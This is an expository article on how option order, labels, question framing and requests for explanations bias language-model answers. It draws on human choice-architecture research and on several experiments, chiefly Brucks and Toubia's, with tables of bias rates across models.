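# Prompt Sensitivity as Choice Architecture: How Order, Labels, Framing and Requests for Reasons Bias Language Model Answers

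## Choice architecture in people and in prompts

Language models often answer the same question differently when only its form changes. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the prompt is the text that a user supplies. Suppose a prompt contains three lists of five countries each, headed Set A, Set B and Set C, and asks whether Set B or Set C is closer to Set A. Set B includes Portugal and Set C includes Mongolia. The model answers "B". The user then swaps the contents of Set B and Set C and asks again. The model still answers "B", so it has now picked the list with Mongolia instead of the list with Portugal.

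Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked three models questions of this kind. In one arrangement, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked B about nine times in ten. They varied the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question, and whether the prompt asks for reasons, and they call these features prompt architecture. The name echoes choice architecture, a term from research on human decisions. Psychologists and survey researchers had already studied the human version of the problem for decades, and their definitions and experimental designs apply quite well to prompts. The analogy alone is no evidence that the causes are the same in models.

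### Choice architecture and procedure invariance

*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) defines a choice architect as the person who creates the environment in which other people decide. Its opening example is an imaginary director of school food services who finds, without changing the menu, that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. Choice architecture is the way a choice is presented (the order of the options, their labels, the wording, and the default if the chooser does nothing), as distinct from the options themselves.

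The director might try to arrange the food so that the children pick what they would have picked on their own. Thaler and colleagues doubt that this policy means much, because the food has to be in some order and the children's picks depend on that order. They also tell a story from Thaler's classroom, where the doors opened outward but had large handles that looked made for pulling. Students who left early pulled them. Thaler pointed this out to the class, and most of those who left after that still pulled. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that a person can know that a feature is misleading and still act on it.

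Theories of rational choice rule out such effects. According to *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), they require that a preference depend neither on how the options are described (description invariance) nor on how the preference is elicited (procedure invariance). Brucks and Toubia use "procedure invariance" for both, which is sensible for prompts because a new description and a new method are both new text. In this broader sense, procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking a question yield the same answer.

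A violation is an error even when nobody knows the right answer. No reference book says which of two lists of countries is closer to a third. But the model's two answers contradict each other: on the first the Portugal list is closer than the Mongolia list, and on the second it is not. At most one of these can be true, so the model was wrong at least once, and an observer can know that without knowing when. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare the requirement to eyesight. Of two neighbouring mountains, the one that looks taller should not become the shorter one because the viewer has moved. (The converse does not hold. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would satisfy procedure invariance perfectly.)

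Preferences are harder, because there may be no fact for the two answers to contradict. Slovic's main example comes from an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers had to choose, they took the two bets about equally often. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot 88 percent of the time, and so did 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet. Choosing and pricing both measure which bet a person values more, but for these people they gave opposite results.

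Someone who holds to such a pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler values the long shot at 12 chips and the safe bet at 9, but prefers the safe bet in a straight choice. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12, lets her trade it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 9. She is 3 chips down and otherwise back where she started, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle. So something is wrong with the pair of answers, even if neither is false by itself. Economists suspected that the experiments were at fault and tried to eliminate the pattern with higher stakes and tighter controls, but it survived in most of their studies. Slovic leaves open whether the choice or the price shows what the gambler really wants. She may have had no settled preference until somebody asked.

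### Four findings about people

The comparison between prompts and human choices rests mostly on four lines of research.

The first study, *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), examines the order of answers in surveys. It uses the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, in which respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities of a child and picked the three most desirable. Good manners came first on the standard card, and 26.4 percent of the 905 people analyzed who saw that card picked it. Another 446 people saw the list in reverse, with manners last, and 10.1 percent picked it. Consideration for others rose from 24.9 percent when it was eleventh on the standard card to 39.5 percent when it was third on the reversed one. Krosnick and Alwin call a preference for early options a primacy effect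 and a preference for late ones a recency effect. Their theory predicts primacy when people read the options themselves and recency when an interviewer reads them aloud. Assignment to the two cards was not purely random, but they argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Honesty was the most common choice on both cards, so order did not determine every result.

A framing effect is a change of answer between wordings that are meant to be logically equivalent. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programs. Under the first, 200 people will be saved. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. The first program, which has a sure outcome, was chosen by 72 percent. A second group of 155 read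 the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die, and under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure program.

The other two findings are about giving reasons, and they suggest different effects. Tetlock, a psychologist, defines accountability as pressure to justify one's views to others. It can make people more careful. They often criticise their own reasoning in advance if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. But accountability does not always have this effect. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when it weakens biases, has no effect or makes them worse. In a later interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said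 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the helpful form also requires an audience people respect and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, found that writing down reasons can change what people choose. They let 43 students choose a poster to take home: a Monet, a Van Gogh, or one of three humorous posters. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these, 14 of 22 (64 percent) chose one of the paintings, compared with 20 of 21 (95 percent) of the other students. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons settle on features that are easy to put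 into words, which may not be the features that had moved them before. The sample is small, but the students knew that nobody would collect what they wrote, so the result is hard to attribute to an audience. A justification request, an instruction in a prompt to give reasons for the answer, resembles both considering reasons privately and giving them to an audience, and the human research alone does not settle which effect to expect from it.

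### What a language model receives

A person filling in a questionnaire can tell the question from the layout, but the difference is less clear-cut for a language model. Software splits the whole prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), which the model processes as one sequence. That sequence includes the instructions, the countries, the letters B and C, and the request for an explanation. From it the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a single letter, most of the probability will normally fall on "B" and "C". The software selects one token and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text.

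How the software selects a token depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so if "B" has 60 percent and "C" has 40, repeated runs give "B" about six times in ten. Lower temperatures favor the most probable token more strongly; at 0.5 the same model would give "B" about 69 percent of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so it gives "B" every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The same change in the model's probabilities can therefore look small or large in an experiment, depending on the temperature. If swapping the two lists moves the probability of "B" from 55 to 45 percent, the modest shift takes many runs to detect at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the answer flips completely.

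It is also less surprising that the letters affect the answer. The model processes the token "B" in the same way as the token "Portugal", and can only have learned from its training how much weight to give each. Position and lettering sometimes do carry information in ordinary text; writers may, for instance, put the more important item first. Brucks and Toubia raise this as one possible source of the effects, but say they do not know why any single feature has its effect.

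The reasons a model gives also become part of the sequence. They affect the probabilities for its answer only if the model writes them first. A thinking model has learned to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so its answer depends on that reasoning whether or not the user asks for reasons.

### Separating the form from the content

A methodological artifact is a result caused by how someone asked a question rather than by what they meant to measure. The repeated "B" in the opening example looks like one, but the swap doesn't let us tell which feature caused it, because the user changed each list's position and letter at the same time. The model may have an order bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position, or a label bias, a tendency to choose it because of the letter, number or symbol attached to it.

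The remedy is to vary the two features separately. Either list can come first, and the first list can carry either letter, which makes four prompts. The table shows what three simple kinds of chooser would pick. Set A stays at the top throughout.

| Prompt | First option | Second option | Always takes the first | Always takes B | Finds the Portugal list closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: Portugal | C: Mongolia | Portugal | Portugal | Portugal |
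| 2 | C: Portugal | B: Mongolia | Portugal | Mongolia | Portugal |
| 3 | B: Mongolia | C: Portugal | Mongolia | Mongolia | Portugal |
| 4 | C: Mongolia | B: Portugal | Mongolia | Portugal | Portugal |

The opening example used only prompts 1 and 3, on which the chooser that always takes the first option and the chooser that always takes B behave identically. They differ on prompts 2 and 4. This experiment has a full factorial design, meaning that it runs every combination of the features being varied. Each additional feature with two settings doubles the number of prompts, but the design makes it possible to test whether one feature changes the effect of another, such as whether order matters more when the prompt asks for no reasons. The four prompts are also counterbalanced, with each list appearing equally often in each position and under each letter.

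Counterbalancing lets the experimenter measure bias without an answer key. The chooser that judges by content takes the first option in two of the four prompts and the letter B in two of the four, and would do so even if it favoured the Mongolia list. A model with neither bias should therefore pick the first option half the time and B half the time, and a consistent departure from half in either case is bias by construction.

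An effect of form has to be consistent. At any temperature above 0, a model can randomly answer "B" on one run and "C" on the next with the same prompt. Brucks and Toubia dealt with this by setting the temperature to 0. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, kept it at 1, drew 50 answers to each of two forms of a survey question, and compared the two sets. A difference of a few answers on one question could easily be luck, so they averaged the change over all the question pairs of a given type (271 for reversed options) and tested whether the average differed from zero. They didn't need correct answers for this either, so they could use questions that asked for opinions, as most of theirs did.

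People also confuse these effects with social prejudice, perhaps because both are usually called "bias". When a model associates "nurse" with women and "doctor" with men, it is responding to what the words mean, and the worry is how it treats a group of people. An order bias favours whoever comes first. A model that compares two job applicants may have both faults. Counterbalancing puts each applicant first equally often, so neither gains from the order over the whole set of prompts. A prejudice about the applicants' names would remain, because each name stays with its applicant in either position.

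## An experiment that varied all four features at once

A change that weakens one bias may strengthen another, and an experiment that varies a single feature cannot detect this. In Study 1, Brucks and Toubia varied order, labels, framing and the justification request together. Their framework of prompt architecture is based mainly on this experiment. Its percentages apply to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, not to the newer models people use in late 2026.

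### The task and its 32 versions

The task comes from a 1984 psychology paper, Gati and Tversky's *Weighting common and distinctive features in perceptual and conceptual judgments*, which measured how people's judgments of similarity change when, for instance, an experimenter adds glasses to one drawn face or to both. In the version that Brucks and Toubia gave to GPT-4, the model sees a reference set and two candidate sets, and has to name the candidate that is closer to the reference or the one that is farther from it. Each set has five items from one category, such as countries. For each of six categories, the researchers made 30 triplets (one reference set and two candidates) by drawing items at random from a list. They put each triplet into 32 prompts, which cover every combination of five factors with two settings each.

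| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Type of label | Letters: A, B and C | Symbols: #, % and an asterisk |
| Order of labels | B before C, or % before the asterisk | C before B, or the asterisk before % |
| Order of sets | Set 2 before Set 3 | Set 3 before Set 2 |
| Framing | Which set is "closer"? | Which set is "farther"? |
| Justification request | "don't explain it" | "with an explanation" |

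Set 1 is always the reference and is always labeled A or #. Varying the four features takes five factors because labels account for two of them, the kind of mark and which mark comes first. With 30 triplets in each of six categories and 32 prompts per triplet, there are 5,760 queries. Brucks and Toubia sent them in February 2024 to the June 13, 2023 version of GPT-4, with the temperature set to 0.

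GPT-4 failed to complete the task in 313 of 5,760 cases (5.43 percent), and the researchers dropped these, leaving 5,447 answers. Dropping them could have unbalanced the design, but it cannot explain the main result on order. Even if GPT-4 had picked the second option in all 313, it would still have picked the first in about 60 percent of the 5,760 cases.

Because the 32 prompts are counterbalanced, any overall preference for a position or a letter is an error. The random drawing also makes it possible to check for bias within a single prompt. Set 2 and Set 3 don't differ systematically, so a model should pick each about equally often over many triplets.

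The same logic does not extend to framing and justification. A request for reasons might change an answer by improving it. "Closer" and "farther" may also not be exact opposites. Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* suggests that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinguishing features when they judge difference. A candidate that shares many features with the reference but also differs from it in many ways could then be judged both the more similar and the more different. For framing and justification, Study 1 can cleanly measure only whether they strengthen or weaken the order and label biases.

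### Order against labels in GPT-4

GPT-4 picked the first option in 63.21 percent of cases, and when the labels were letters, it picked B over C in 74.27 percent. Both results would be very unlikely by chance (p < .001 for each). They contradict GPT-4's claim, in a reply that Brucks and Toubia reproduce, that "my answer will only be driven by the actual items in each set".

The article also gives 63.21 percent as the rate for B, in a sentence that compares letters with symbols. This looks like a copying error, because the rate for the first option is the same number, and the rates for B average about 74 percent in each of the breakdowns by framing and by justification.

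| Prompts | First option chosen (%) | B chosen over C, letter prompts only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.21 | 74.27 |
| With letters | 53.55 | 74.27 |
| With symbols | 73.35 | |
| No explanation | 67.87 | 78.76 |
| With an explanation | 58.28 | 69.50 |
| "Closer" | 70.36 | 79.68 |
| "Farther" | 56.37 | 68.60 |

The largest gap in the table is between letters and symbols. Symbols nearly removed the label bias, with GPT-4 choosing the percent sign over the asterisk in only 54.16 percent of cases, but the order bias went from slight to strong. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on position when the labels are weaker cues, and they conclude that removing one bias may let another dominate.

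The averages also show where the change happened. Let *p* be the rate at which GPT-4 chose B when B came first, and *q* the rate when B came second. The overall rate for B is the average of *p* and *q*. The overall rate for the first option is the average of *p* and 100 − *q*, because whenever B is second and the model does not choose it, it has chosen the first option. Solving for letters gives a *p* of about 78 percent and a *q* of about 71. The same calculation for the % sign gives about 78 and 31. (The failed responses leave the groups slightly unequal, so these figures are approximate.)

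When the favoured label was also in first place, GPT-4 picked it about 78 percent of the time with either kind of label. When label and position conflicted, GPT-4 usually chose B from second place if the labels were letters, but usually chose whatever came first if they were symbols. Switching from letters to symbols would not have made GPT-4 attend more to the countries when the two cues agreed, and when they conflicted it would mostly have changed which irrelevant feature decided the answer.

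Summaries of the experiment tend to omit that the preference for the first option depended on the labels. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), a press release from the authors' school, describes an overwhelming preference for the first option however the user writes the prompt, and its headline mentions a bias for "Option A". But when the options were labeled with letters, GPT-4 chose the first one only slightly more than half the time. The letter A always labeled the reference set, so the model was never asked to choose it.

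### Framing and requests for reasons

Both biases were stronger when the prompt asked which set was closer. With letters, GPT-4 named B in 79.68 percent of the "closer" prompts and 68.60 percent of the "farther" ones. Each "closer" prompt has a matching "farther" prompt that differs only in the framing. Since the two rates add up to about 148 percent, GPT-4 must have judged the set labelled B to be both closer and farther in at least about 48 percent of the pairs, leaving failed responses aside. Tversky and Gati's point about people allows for some such answers, but it cannot explain why GPT-4 so often chose the set labelled B, because each set carried that label equally often.

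Brucks and Toubia offer two guesses about why the framing mattered. First, the model may treat a set's label and position as part of what it is comparing. B is nearer to A in the alphabet than C is, and the first option is nearer to the reference set on the page, so both would look "closer". This can't be the whole explanation, because "farther" should then have pushed GPT-4 towards C and the second option, and it still favoured B and the first. At most, the guess explains the difference between the two framings, but not the preference that appears under both. Second, they suggest that "closer" is the more common question, and that the model behaves like people who take mental shortcuts with familiar material. Study 1 tests neither guess.

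Asking for an explanation reduced both biases by nine or ten percentage points but didn't eliminate either. This reduction is consistent with the more favourable findings on accountability in people. But the prompt only asked for a precise answer "with an explanation", so a model could answer first and explain afterwards, too late for its reasons to affect the choice. The drop in bias also doesn't show that the explained answers were better judgments about the countries. Brucks and Toubia warn that asking for an explanation might introduce a different bias towards whatever is easiest to put into words, for example towards a job candidate with a higher grade average.

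### The most biased prompts

GPT-4 was most biased when the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and the question asked which was closer, a combination many users would write without thinking. It answered B in 91.67 percent of these cases. Llama 3.1 was most biased when the labels were #, % and * in that order and the question again asked for the closer set. It chose the set labelled % in 99.44 percent of cases. Of the individual prompts, which also fixed the order of the sets, the most biased led to the choice of Set 2 for every triplet in every category.

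The favoured label was also the first option in both of these combinations, so neither figure measures order bias or label bias alone. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, cites the 91.67 percent figure as the rate at which GPT-4 selected a single option slot. It does so while discussing whether the letter or the position is responsible, but the figure does not separate the two.

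Because the temperature was 0, the rate of 91.67 percent measures how often B was the more probable answer, not how much more probable it was. A model that gave B a probability of 51 percent on every prompt would show a bias of 100 percent. The rate is still the relevant number for a user who runs a prompt once at temperature 0, since that user sees only the more probable answer.

People outside experiments also don't order the options at random. Brucks and Toubia point out that users may list their favourite first, and a model with an order bias would then tend to confirm that preference.

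### GPT-3 and Llama 3.1

Brucks and Toubia repeated the experiment on an older model, GPT-3, and on Llama 3.1. Both showed order and label biases, but the pattern differed between models.

| Model | First option (%) | B over C (%) | % over the asterisk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.16 | 64.10 | 77.15 |
| GPT-4 | 63.21 | 74.27 | 54.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.14 | 76.70 | 76.73 |

Using symbols instead of letters as labels reduced label bias only in GPT-4. Llama 3.1 favoured % over the asterisk as strongly as it favoured B over C, and GPT-3 had a stronger preference between the symbols than between the letters. Someone who switched to symbols in Llama 3.1 because they had worked in GPT-4 could have ended up with Llama 3.1's worst prompt. Asking for an explanation weakened the first-option bias in GPT-4 but strengthened it in GPT-3. The individual prompts that came closest to an even split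 also differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

The article says that GPT-3 had less order bias than GPT-4 and more label bias. The claim about labels is true only for symbols. For letters, GPT-3's 64.10 percent is well below GPT-4's 74.27, and it looks higher only when compared with the mistaken 63.21. GPT-4 was therefore more biased than GPT-3 on order and letters, and less biased on symbols. Brucks and Toubia's more cautious statement, that the changes between the two models are not necessarily for the better, still holds after the correction.

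### How far the results reach

Study 1 is strong evidence that all four features affected these three models and that the effect of one feature depended on the others, but it is much weaker evidence about why. Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favour common tokens, so they choose B over C because B is more frequent in text, and that unusual labels weaken this preference. GPT-4's results fit this account. The other two models' results fit only if we also assume that % has at least as large an advantage over the asterisk as B has over C.

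The size of the effects also depends on the task. Two sets of five randomly drawn countries will often be about equally close to the reference, so a small bias toward one label is enough to decide the answer. The same bias might never change the answer to a question with one clearly better option, so 63 percent is not the rate at which GPT-4 took the first option in general. The results are still relevant because people do ask models to separate nearly equal options, such as two similar job applicants. A second study by Brucks and Toubia, which also tested whether it helps to disclose that the order is random, used the same kind of task but made the comparison easier by replacing the sets of five with single words. The first option was still chosen 64.29 percent of the time.

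The experiment's most obvious limit is its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the date when the GPT-4 version in Study 1 would stop accepting requests through the standard API. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 also gives only two data points, too few to show a trend. Newer results on how bias changes across models are more encouraging than Brucks and Toubia were. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, is considerably smaller in larger models. It also finds that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces the bias in almost all the models tested, none of which ran as thinking models. The request for an explanation had a similar effect on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.

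More recent tests of choices without a right answer still find large effects, but their direction varies between models. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) examined 59 model versions, in part by asking for an arbitrary choice among four meaningless labels in changing orders. One version of Cohere's Command model chose the label RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it stood in the list. xAI's Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50. Across 711 combinations of model version, task and label set, the share of first options differed from the expected quarter in 477; it was too high in 266 and too low in 211. A general rule that models prefer the first option would therefore be wrong for a large part of this sample. The method of moving labels and positions independently still works as well here as it did on GPT-4.

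The interaction between labels and order may also have a parallel when models write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied where models put the correct answer in the questions they write. When the researchers removed the letters from the options, the correct answer moved towards first place across the models. The cause may differ because writing a question is a different task from answering one, but in both cases models favoured the first position more without the familiar letters.

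## Order: choosing an option because of its place

Brucks and Toubia measured order bias as the share of times a model chose the first option across many questions. That share does not establish how a model should answer a single question, or whether a model that always chooses the first option must have made a mistake.

### Permutation invariance

A permutation is a rearrangement of a list. Two options have two permutations, three have six and four have 24. For a permutation π, c(π) is the option the model picks when the options appear in that order, identified by its content rather than its place or letter. The model is permutation invariant on the question if c(π) = c(π′) for every two permutations π and π′. At temperatures above 0, the probability that the model picks a given option must be the same in every order.

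Order bias is a systematic tendency to choose an option because of its place. When the order of K options is counterbalanced, a model with this bias consistently picks some places more than 1/K of the time and others less.

A model can also violate permutation invariance in a way that this average does not show. Suppose that, on questions with two options, a model always picks the first option for half of the questions and the last for the other half. It picks the first option 50 percent of the time, so its positional skew (the overall departure from 1/K) is zero, even though the order determined every answer. The flip rate (the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order) would detect this.

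*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* uses a weaker condition that requires only that a model's total accuracy be about the same in every order. Individual answers may change as long as the numbers of correct answers gained and lost roughly cancel.

### When the options are equally good

Suppose a model values two hotel rooms equally, one for its view and one for its bath, and always takes whichever is listed first. Swapping their order changes its choice, so it violates permutation invariance. But it has not misjudged either room, because neither choice leaves it worse off.

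The two answers about the lists of countries contradicted each other, but choosing either of two equally good rooms implies only that it is at least as good as the other. If the prompt allows only one answer, the model can't report a tie.

An observer still learns nothing about the rooms from the choice, and the habit can affect other people. If a company lists equally good job applicants alphabetically, the one whose name comes first always gets the job.

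In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models, none in a thinking mode, a choice between two investment portfolios with the same expected return and risk. Nine of the twelve put, on average, more than 95 percent of the probability on one of the two slots. Of the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, six favoured the first slot.

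Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. They add that it appears only when the portfolios are identical, and that all twelve models favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. However, they averaged that last result over the two orders, so it does not by itself show that a model would pick the better portfolio in each order. In their summary, they also mention a bias between "nearly identical" options, and in that case the investor would not end up with the same portfolio either way.

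### Tie-breaking and distorted judgment

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish two reasons why a choice might depend on order. In tie-breaking, the model has no preference and chooses by position. In distortion, it has a preference, but the order overrides it.

At temperature 0, a preference weaker than the order bias looks the same as indifference. Yin and colleagues describe a model that values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. With *a* first, the model compares 5.2 with 5.1 and picks *a*. With *b* first, it compares 5.3 with 5 and picks *b*. It always picks the first option, as it would if it valued both equally.

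Randomness can reveal the difference. Add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option. The model now picks *a* with probability 0.625 when *a* comes first, and *b* with probability 0.875 when *b* comes first. Over both orders it picks *b* 62.5 percent of the time, whereas an indifferent model would pick it 50 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore ask each question at temperature 0 and again, many times, at temperature 1, and sort preferences into three kinds:

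- A preference for *b* is robust if the model picks *b* in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if the order decides the answer at temperature 0, but the model picks *b* more than half the time over both orders at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if the order decides at temperature 0 and the two options come out even at temperature 1.

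The study tested three fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on two tasks: picking the better of two colours for a child's room, and picking the stronger of two résumés for a job as a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. Each task had four tiers of quality, and both options in a pair came from the same tier. GPT-4o-mini's best colours included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its worst included Onyx and Obsidian. The colour prompt named the two colours with "or" between them, so no letter or number label could have influenced the answer.

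The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues also repeated the colour task on a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Task and model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
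| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

The favoured position changed with the quality of the options. GPT-4o-mini chose the first résumé in all 192 comparisons between two of the best résumés, and the second in all 192 between two of the weakest. Averaging over the quality tiers would hide much of this effect. Llama 3 8B never picked the first of two weak résumés, but its overall rate of picking the first was about 43 percent, which looks like a mild bias.

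With three options, some models favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the third tier. But Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and the last when choosing among three colours from its second tier.

Yin and colleagues ran 600 comparisons on each of 24 pairs to separate distortion from tie-breaking, using one pair for every combination of task, model and tier (excluding Claude 4 Sonnet). They found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. Most preferences were slight, such as 56 percent to 44, but Llama 3 8B picked one third-tier résumé 66 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so some of these preferences are real.

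The résumé results are stronger evidence of distorted judgment than the colour results. In the colour task, the model answers with the name of a colour, and it might choose a name because the phrase is more common, regardless of which colour suits a child's room. In the résumé task, each résumé appeared equally often under each of two applicants' names, so a preference for a name cannot explain the result.

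Neither set of results shows how often order overrides a preference in ordinary use. Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither option consistently won, and when they compared options from neighbouring tiers, models favoured the better ones. So the options that a model rejected because of order were usually only slightly better by its own measure. For near-ties, though, order had a large effect compared with gender, a better-known source of bias. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man's résumé with a woman's, it picked the woman about 55 percent of the time and the candidate in its favoured position about 93 percent of the time.

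### Moving the right answer in an exam

Because exam questions have known answers, researchers can test whether a model's accuracy depends on where the right answer appears. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, from October 2026, does this with the roughly 14,000 four-option questions of MMLU. The researchers ran the exam four times, with every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D. They measured a model's bias as the difference between its best and worst accuracy over the four runs. They tested eight models at temperature 0 without thinking modes, and asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with or without five worked examples in the prompt.

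| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
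| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The figures are in percentage points. The largest is for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. Its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B in prompts with five examples. Without the examples, its accuracy varied by 15.3 points. Lost knowledge can't explain a drop that large, so the examples must have changed how the model selected a letter. The researchers suggest that the right answers in the examples may not have been spread evenly across the letters.

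Larger models did better than Qwen3-1.7B, but the table only weakly supports a steady improvement with size. On direct answers without examples, the range was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4, the largest model of known size in the test.

A model's range can also shrink because it knows more answers, even if its habit is just as strong. Suppose a model answers correctly when it knows the answer and otherwise picks the first option. If it knows 80 percent of the answers, it scores 100 percent when the right answer is first and 80 percent when it is anywhere else, a range of 20 points. If it knows 95 percent, the range falls to 5 points, although it still picks the first option whenever it doesn't know. Larger models may have smaller ranges partly because they have fewer questions to guess on.

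Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect. Without examples, it reduced the range in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and increased DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4 points. With five examples, it reduced the range in every model except GPT-5.2, whose range rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. The letters always ran from A to D down the page, so these figures do not separate order bias from label bias.

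The ranges were often much larger in other languages than in English, even with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B had a range of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-235B's range in Chinese was only 3.1. DeepSeek-V4 was an exception, with a range of at most 3.4 in all five languages. A small range in English is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's range in Chinese or Arabic.

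The paper also describes thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias". This claim rests on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with thinking turned on. Most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, because DeepSeek-V4 already showed little position bias with a step-by-step prompt and had little room to improve.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides some support from eight more thinking models. Ku shuffled the answer choices for 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no significant change in any model's accuracy. For GPT-5, the shuffle turned three right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. Total accuracy is a weak test for position bias, because the right answers are spread over all the letters before and after a shuffle, so a model biased toward A would gain on some questions and lose on others. But Ku also counted how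 often each model picked each letter and found no significant departure from an even spread.

In the two smallest models, the answers to about 30 and 25 percent of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Much of this was probably randomness. When Ku asked these models each unshuffled question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 35 and 45 percent of the questions.

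All of this evidence about thinking models comes from questions with one right answer, which a model can often work out. When the choice is closer, order still affects much stronger models. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sounder of two nearly identical research plans about 66 percent of the time, but picked it in both orders for only 43 percent of the pairs.

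### The causal-mask account

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why models treat the start of a list differently from the end by examining the transformer, the design that nearly all language models share. A transformer processes the prompt in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. A rule called the causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. When a model compares two résumés, the tokens of the second can therefore take in information from the first, but not the reverse.

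The effect compounds over layers. If each token in a three-token prompt attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the third token is an even mixture of all three after one layer. The next layer mixes the three again, but by then the second token is half made up of the first, which is itself unchanged. The table shows the rounded percentage of the third token that comes from each original token after this second layer.

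| Layers | From the first token | From the second token | From the third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | 79 | 18 | 4 |

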